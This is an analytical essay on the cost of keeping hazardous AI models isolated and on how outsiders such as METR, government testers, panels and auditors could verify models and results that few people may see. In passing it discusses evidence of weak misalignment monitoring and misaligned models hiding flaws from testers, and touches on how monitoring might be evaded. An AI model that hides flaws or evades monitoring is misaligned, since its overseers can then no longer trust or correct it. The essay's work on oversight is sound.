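A reviewer who reads 200 words a minute for six hours gets through 72,000 words. If two people must read every file, as at Livermore, releasing everything would take about 278 reviewers, and releasing 1 percent would take about three. At $250,000 a year for each reviewer, including overheads, releasing 1 percent would cost about $750,000 a year. Releasing everything would cost about $70 million, as much as the department wants to spend on NNSA's secure AI computing at Pacific Northwest.

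Scientists would not need to release all of the model's answers. At the same reading speed, a scientist would spend more than four hours a day just reading her own 50 answers, and many would be dead ends or explanations that only she needed. Releasing one percent of the words would mean 500 words per scientist per day, or about a page. If each scientist released only two 6,000-word papers a year, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 words per working day, which two people could do part-time.

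The reading speed is probably too optimistic. Deciding whether a laboratory procedure would help a terrorist takes more thought than reading it, and if reviewers worked at a quarter of the speed, the number needed for 1 percent would rise from three to about 11. Word counts also can't predict the review time for every kind of answer. A virus's genome may be 30,000 letters long, and no reviewer could judge it by reading. The host would need software to compare it with known pathogens, and the software could miss a design unlike any of them.

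Work that stays inside the facility needs no release review. This suits the weapons program, because designers with clearances mostly write for directors and officials who also have them. But the details of a new vaccine can't stay inside, because a manufacturer has to know how to make it, regulators have to examine the evidence, and other scientists will want to know why it works. A host could keep the model's discarded ideas secret, but it would eventually have to release most of the information that made the successful ones useful.

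### Vetted users and open siblings

OpenAI chose to keep GPT-Rosalind on its own servers and control who may use it. To qualify, an organization must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have safeguards against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. In April 2026 only business customers in the United States could qualify, but in September OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute.

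These scientists can use live databases and their own laboratories, and they can publish without government review. But the weights stay on servers that customers can reach over the internet. OpenAI also depends on each customer to choose trustworthy users, and it cannot carry out government background investigations. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many applicants it rejected or whether any approved user tried to misuse the model. So there is better public evidence that vetted access keeps a model useful than that it keeps the model safe.

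Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was another form of vetted access, and it gave defenders a head start in cybersecurity. An air gap would have made their work much harder, because software companies would have had to bring their code into a secure building, and every report of a flaw would have needed review before programmers could fix it.

A host could also divide access into tiers. OpenAI already does something like this for biology. Anyone can use its database plugin with the company's ordinary models, while only approved organizations can use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes separate access for government partners and vetted developers working on defenses against biological threats. An isolated machine could be the highest tier, used only for the few questions blocked at the lower ones. Most scientists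 would then never need a clearance. Deciding which questions belong there would be difficult, since someone could split a dangerous question into several that look harmless.

Another possibility is to release an open version of the model, trained in the same way but without the hazardous data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. An open model like this could help most biologists, but not those studying the excluded viruses. Anyone who downloaded it could also try to train it on the missing data.

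| Arrangement | Who can use the hazardous abilities | Live databases | New versions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | People with clearances at a few sites | No | Someone has to bring them in | Few users and slow release of results |
| Vetted access | Approved organizations, possibly worldwide | Yes | Available on release | Weights on connected servers |
| Tiers with an isolated top level | A small group with clearances | Only in the lower tiers | Delayed only at the top | Sorting the questions correctly |
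| Open sibling | Nobody, if the filtering works | Yes | Available on release | Little help with the omitted subjects |

The host could offer an open sibling alongside the isolated model. NVIDIA, which supplies chips for both of the new Los Alamos machines, says Vision will let more scientists test methods and explore ideas before moving to "higher-consequence work." Biologists could develop a method with the sibling, then take only the final questions to the isolated model. They would spend less time in the vault, and reviewers would have fewer answers to read.

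### Is isolation worth its price?

The case for isolation depends on how bad the harm could be. Assume that isolating a model costs $500 million a year, mostly in lost research, and cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Isolation would be worth it if the catastrophe would cost more than $100 billion. The COVID-19 pandemic cost far more than that, so even a small reduction in the risk of an engineered pandemic could justify very expensive isolation.

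Delay also matters less in fields that are already slow. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to US approval, according to OpenAI. A single 205-day wait for a clearance would add only 4 to 6 percent to that. Repeated delays during the experiments would add more, but a team that needed the model only once, to find a promising target, might hardly notice the delay.

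Critics can accept this reasoning but dispute the numbers. Isolation can halve the risk only if people cannot get the same help elsewhere. If a competitor released a similar model, isolation might reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The catastrophe would then have to cost more than $5 trillion to justify the same $500 million. Losing research can also lead to deaths, including in a pandemic, when scientists would most need a model with knowledge of dangerous viruses.

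Comparing isolation with unrestricted release also overstates its value, because vetted access might prevent much of the same harm while keeping most of the scientific benefit. The extra protection isolation offers over vetted access has to justify its additional drawbacks. This is more likely when foreign spies are likely to want the weights, or when a single answer could do enormous damage.

A model that could break widely used encryption might lose little of its usefulness in isolation. Relatively few cryptographers would need it, some of them already have clearances, and they could recommend replacement encryption without publishing the attack. A general biology model would probably lose more, because much of its value would come from thousands of scientists trying out ideas in their own laboratories. Its developer could give vetted users the general model and isolate only a version trained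 on the most dangerous experiments.

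## Who could examine a model that few people may see?

Outsiders can sometimes check an AI model's answers without using the model. In October 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. Anyone with the right training could confirm the result from the published proofs. But people can learn little from a correct proof about how reliable the model is on other questions, or whether it is safe to run. Someone has to test the model to find that out, and isolation limits who can.

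### Answers that outsiders can check

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, any method would need time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. The models found methods whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

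Even a machine-checked proof needs a human reader, because someone must confirm that the computer checked the right theorem. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) raised this problem about two cryptographic attacks that Anthropic had found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, runs in a few hours against a weakened version, so anyone with the code can watch it recover the secret keys. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This is harder to check because the claim is about speed, and an expert has to make sure that any formal proof states it correctly.

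Most scientific answers don't come with a proof. Suppose a model gives each of 20 events a 10 percent chance of happening. About two will happen if the model is right and about four if the true chance is 20 percent, but luck could easily produce either number in both cases. With 100 forecasts, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, which are usually far enough apart to tell whether the model is right. Outsiders would therefore need a long record of forecasts and would have to wait for the events.

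An estimate of toxicity can take even more work to check. Researchers need to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. To check an estimate for a new nerve agent, they would have to make the agent.

Designs vary more in how easily they can be checked. A laboratory can produce a protein and measure whether it binds to its target. However, a test, unlike a proof, covers only the conditions that somebody tried. It could miss a flaw that appears only after five years of use, or one that a misaligned model deliberately hid.

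The host also chooses which answers to release. If a model made 1,000 predictions and the host published only ten correct ones, outsiders would see a perfect record. To measure how often the model is wrong, evaluators have to ask it questions that the host did not pick. To assess its safety, they may also want to test whether its refusals survive further training, examine its internal calculations, or read the logs of how staff use it.

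### What METR saw and readers did not

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had some of this access at Anthropic. The company gave METR an unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought Anthropic's report generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February 2026, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material its evaluators saw, including an internal review, some internal monitoring results, the survey questions and five passages that Anthropic had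 removed from the public version of its report.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. The claim covered a model that Anthropic used only internally, so the public could not test it. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

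METR also wrote that examples withheld from the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made Anthropic look better than the full evidence did, and even a careful reader of the public version would not have known this without METR's warning. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring.

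METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern, but a company would also want to hide such evidence from its competitors. Readers cannot work through the estimate themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

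There are some reasons to trust METR. It has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public, and it said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to and free use of their models, which they could withdraw. After a pilot review in 2025, METR conceded that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

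One of METR's practices would be easy to copy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers then know whether the missing text matters without learning what it contains. The statement can't cover anything a company never showed METR.

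### Government tests behind closed doors

For nuclear weapons, even METR could not do the most important model tests, because an evaluator has to know which answers contain real secrets, and that knowledge is itself Restricted Data. NNSA therefore tested Claude in a classified setting. Outsiders know how accurate the resulting filter was in preliminary trials, but apparently not whether Claude revealed anything dangerous.

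Testers can publish more if they choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI in which novices guided by AI learned to engineer insulin-producing bacteria in a real laboratory. The scientists found that AI can improve a novice's ability to carry out complex experiments, including malicious ones. But their public summary omits how many people took part, how many succeeded and how well people did without AI, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

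The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may be doing far more testing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He approved of the government's approach, though he could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet.

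If this account is right, the government already has a version of cleared review for the most capable models and can act on what it finds. Outsiders do not know which models the NSA examined or what standard it applied, so they cannot tell whether it stopped something dangerous or held back a useful model by mistake. Developers could complain, but those that need the agency's goodwill for their next model have a reason not to.

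### The weaknesses announced on December 5, 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

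The US government heard first. According to VandeHei, private conversations had been going on since the summer, and at least three companies (Google to a lesser extent than the other two) told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

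Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

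Whitehouse's confirmation is useful evidence because his agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and does not sell AI models. But he did not explain how the agency concluded that the discovery was valid. The confirmation was an independent check if the agency repeated the mathematics, but if it mainly relied on the NSA's analysis, both governments were reporting the same assessment.

Nobody outside this group can check how serious the weaknesses are, and severity can vary enormously. Suppose an attacker has to try 2^128 keys and can test 10^18 a second, so that trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. A discovery that cut the number to 2^110 would make the attack 262,144 times faster, but it would still take about 41 million years. One that cut it to 2^80 would reduce the time to two weeks. A hospital deciding whether to replace its systems this year would want to know which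 of these the discovery resembles.

Secrecy also caused confusion. On November 30, Anthropic had openly published a different result, a theoretical quantum attack on some of the newer encryption meant to replace today's. Independent cryptographers could read it and judged the attack impractical. When the NSA issued its warning two days later without details, people could not tell whether it referred to the same research. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger, while cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. The Financial Times linked the warning to the companies' models on December 3, and the companies confirmed the link two days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

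There was still a strong case for withholding the methods. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and simplified AES in July, but its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither affected any system in production. The December findings concern algorithms that are in use now and will take years to replace. Publishing those attacks would let outsiders verify them, but it would also give hostile governments a starting point.

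Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues invented in the 1980s, are a partial solution. They can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, the companies could use one to show that they have a valid attack without publishing it. But they would have to state what they were proving, and an adversary would learn where to look from just the name of the algorithm and the size of the speed-up.

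Goldwasser (2026) drew a different distinction that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supporting careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposing a slowdown in the research. She argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to open inquiry and repeated attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an obvious interest in being allowed to continue, cited her argument in their statement.

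Her argument is strongest if other countries are close to the same discoveries. A pause would then leave defenders ignorant without delaying attackers much, and the NSA could not have issued its December warning if nobody had done the research. Her argument is weaker if the American companies are well ahead and poorly secured, because a thief could then obtain results that would otherwise have taken years. That risk is as much a reason to do the work somewhere more secure as to stop it. The government may be heading that way. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that possible new rules include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.

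Clearances would reduce the number of people who could leak a result, but also the number who could find a mistake in it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. In this case it put out a warning sooner than the companies expected, which suggests that it put its defensive role first, but the public would have no way of knowing about a case in which it kept a weakness secret.

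### Could a rival laboratory check the model?

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warhead work, and AI companies have tried something similar. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found that o3, the OpenAI model installed on Venado, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic was probably not just looking for faults, since it published this result in its competitor's favor. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

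A rival with its own copy of a hazardous model could test it without the host's approval or knowledge, and might find dangerous abilities the host had missed or safety training that was easy to undo. The copy would be much less useful for checking the model's scientific answers, because it would have the same errors. Livermore's weapons code is a useful check on the Los Alamos code because different people wrote it. The equivalent would be a second model that another team had trained separately, though even that would probably share some mistakes, because developers use much of the same public text.

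The second copy would be another target for theft. Even if the rival's security were as good as the host's, the risk of theft would nearly double. A separately trained model would add a similar risk and would also cost money to train.

The rival's staff could avoid most of this by working at the host's site, or by sending questions over an encrypted link. The host would then control the machine, and might show them a better-behaved version of the model. A trusted inspector could check for this by computing a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the hash of the model that scientists use every day. The host could still watch the tests and learn to prepare for them, but that seems a smaller problem than doubling the number of places where a thief could try to steal the model.

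### Panels and inspectors

A standing panel with security clearances, like JASON, would not need its own copy of the model. It could read the unredacted test results, question the staff and ask for new experiments. It would be good at finding weak reasoning, such as a safety claim based on a badly designed survey. If the same people returned every few months, they would also notice when the host had ignored their advice.

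The panel would miss problems that nobody had tested for, and it could quickly fall behind. JASON could study plutonium for years because plutonium ages slowly, but a host might replace its model twice in the time it takes to clear a new panel member. Members would need clearances before the model existed, and some would have to run tests themselves instead of relying on briefings. Such people would be hard to find. VandeHei described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, and a panel drawn largely from one agency would not be very independent of it.

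Federal inspectors general audit their agencies and report to both Congress and the agency head. An inspector general could check whether former employees still had accounts, whether reviewers had the authority they claimed, and whether staff had recorded every copy of the weights. The Department of Energy's inspector general found faults of this kind at Los Alamos after the 2006 theft. The office could also take complaints from employees who were afraid to go to their managers.

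An audit would not reveal whether a model was deceiving its users, and it often comes after something has gone wrong. Inspectors general are not fully protected from political pressure, since a president can remove them, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. But auditors mostly need logs and records, so they would add very little risk of theft. A host within the Department of Energy would already have an inspector general, but a private company would need a contract or a law to give an outside auditor similar powers.

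### Open siblings and published methods

An open sibling, a similar model trained without the hazardous data, would let thousands of people look for faults. They might find that it was overconfident about certain proteins or that a simple trick bypassed its refusals. The hazardous model might well have the same faults, because the same training methods produced both models.

Cleared evaluators could check how many of the faults found in the sibling also occur in the hazardous model. If outsiders found 40 faults in the sibling and evaluators could reproduce 36 of them in the hazardous model, the host could publish that figure safely. But the figure would not cover faults that only the hazardous model had, which could be the most important ones because they might come from the dangerous data. Publishing the sibling would not create another copy of the hazardous weights, though someone could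 still try to train it on the missing data.

A host could publish its methods and keep its results secret, much as the weapons laboratories do with their approach to margins and uncertainties. It could announce its tests and passing scores in advance. Outsiders could then object that a test was too easy, and the host could not quietly lower the standard after a bad result. Outsiders would still have to trust that the host had run the tests properly. Some test questions would also have to stay secret, either because they were dangerous or because a developer could train the model to answer them.

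A host could also publish the hash of a secret result on the day the result was written. When the document came out, anyone could confirm that nobody had changed it. Anthropic and OpenAI could have done this with a dated record of their cryptographic discoveries. Outsiders cannot currently check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but a hash would at least have let them detect any later change to the record.

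### What should stay secret?

People who worry about secrecy can point to the METR reviews, in which the hidden evidence made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, and to NNSA's attempt to withhold an unclassified summary about plutonium. Both institutions had something to gain from withholding the material. A host that alone decides what to release will be tempted to treat embarrassing information as dangerous.

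People who worry about openness have the better argument about methods. A working attack on widely used encryption, or instructions for a more dangerous virus, would be useful to an attacker as soon as it was published, and nobody could take it back. Public verification would add little compared with that harm if a few competent teams with clearances had already repeated the work.

These concerns are mostly about different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. An attacker needs the method, whereas the public mainly needs to know whether the host can control its model, how often its safeguards fail and whether independent reviewers agree with its claims. These needs overlap somewhat, because a detailed account of a monitoring gap could help an insider exploit it. METR dealt with that in October by publishing its judgment without the examples. A host could release more once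 it had fixed the gap. The reviewers, not the host, should decide whether to tell readers that hidden evidence changes the conclusion.

Even the methods may not have to stay secret forever, but choosing a date is difficult. American and British authorities want organizations to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Publishing the December methods after that could still be harmful, because the NSA has revealed that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a new standard cannot protect a message that someone copied in 2026. If some of those messages would still be damaging in 2040, the methods might have to stay secret until then.
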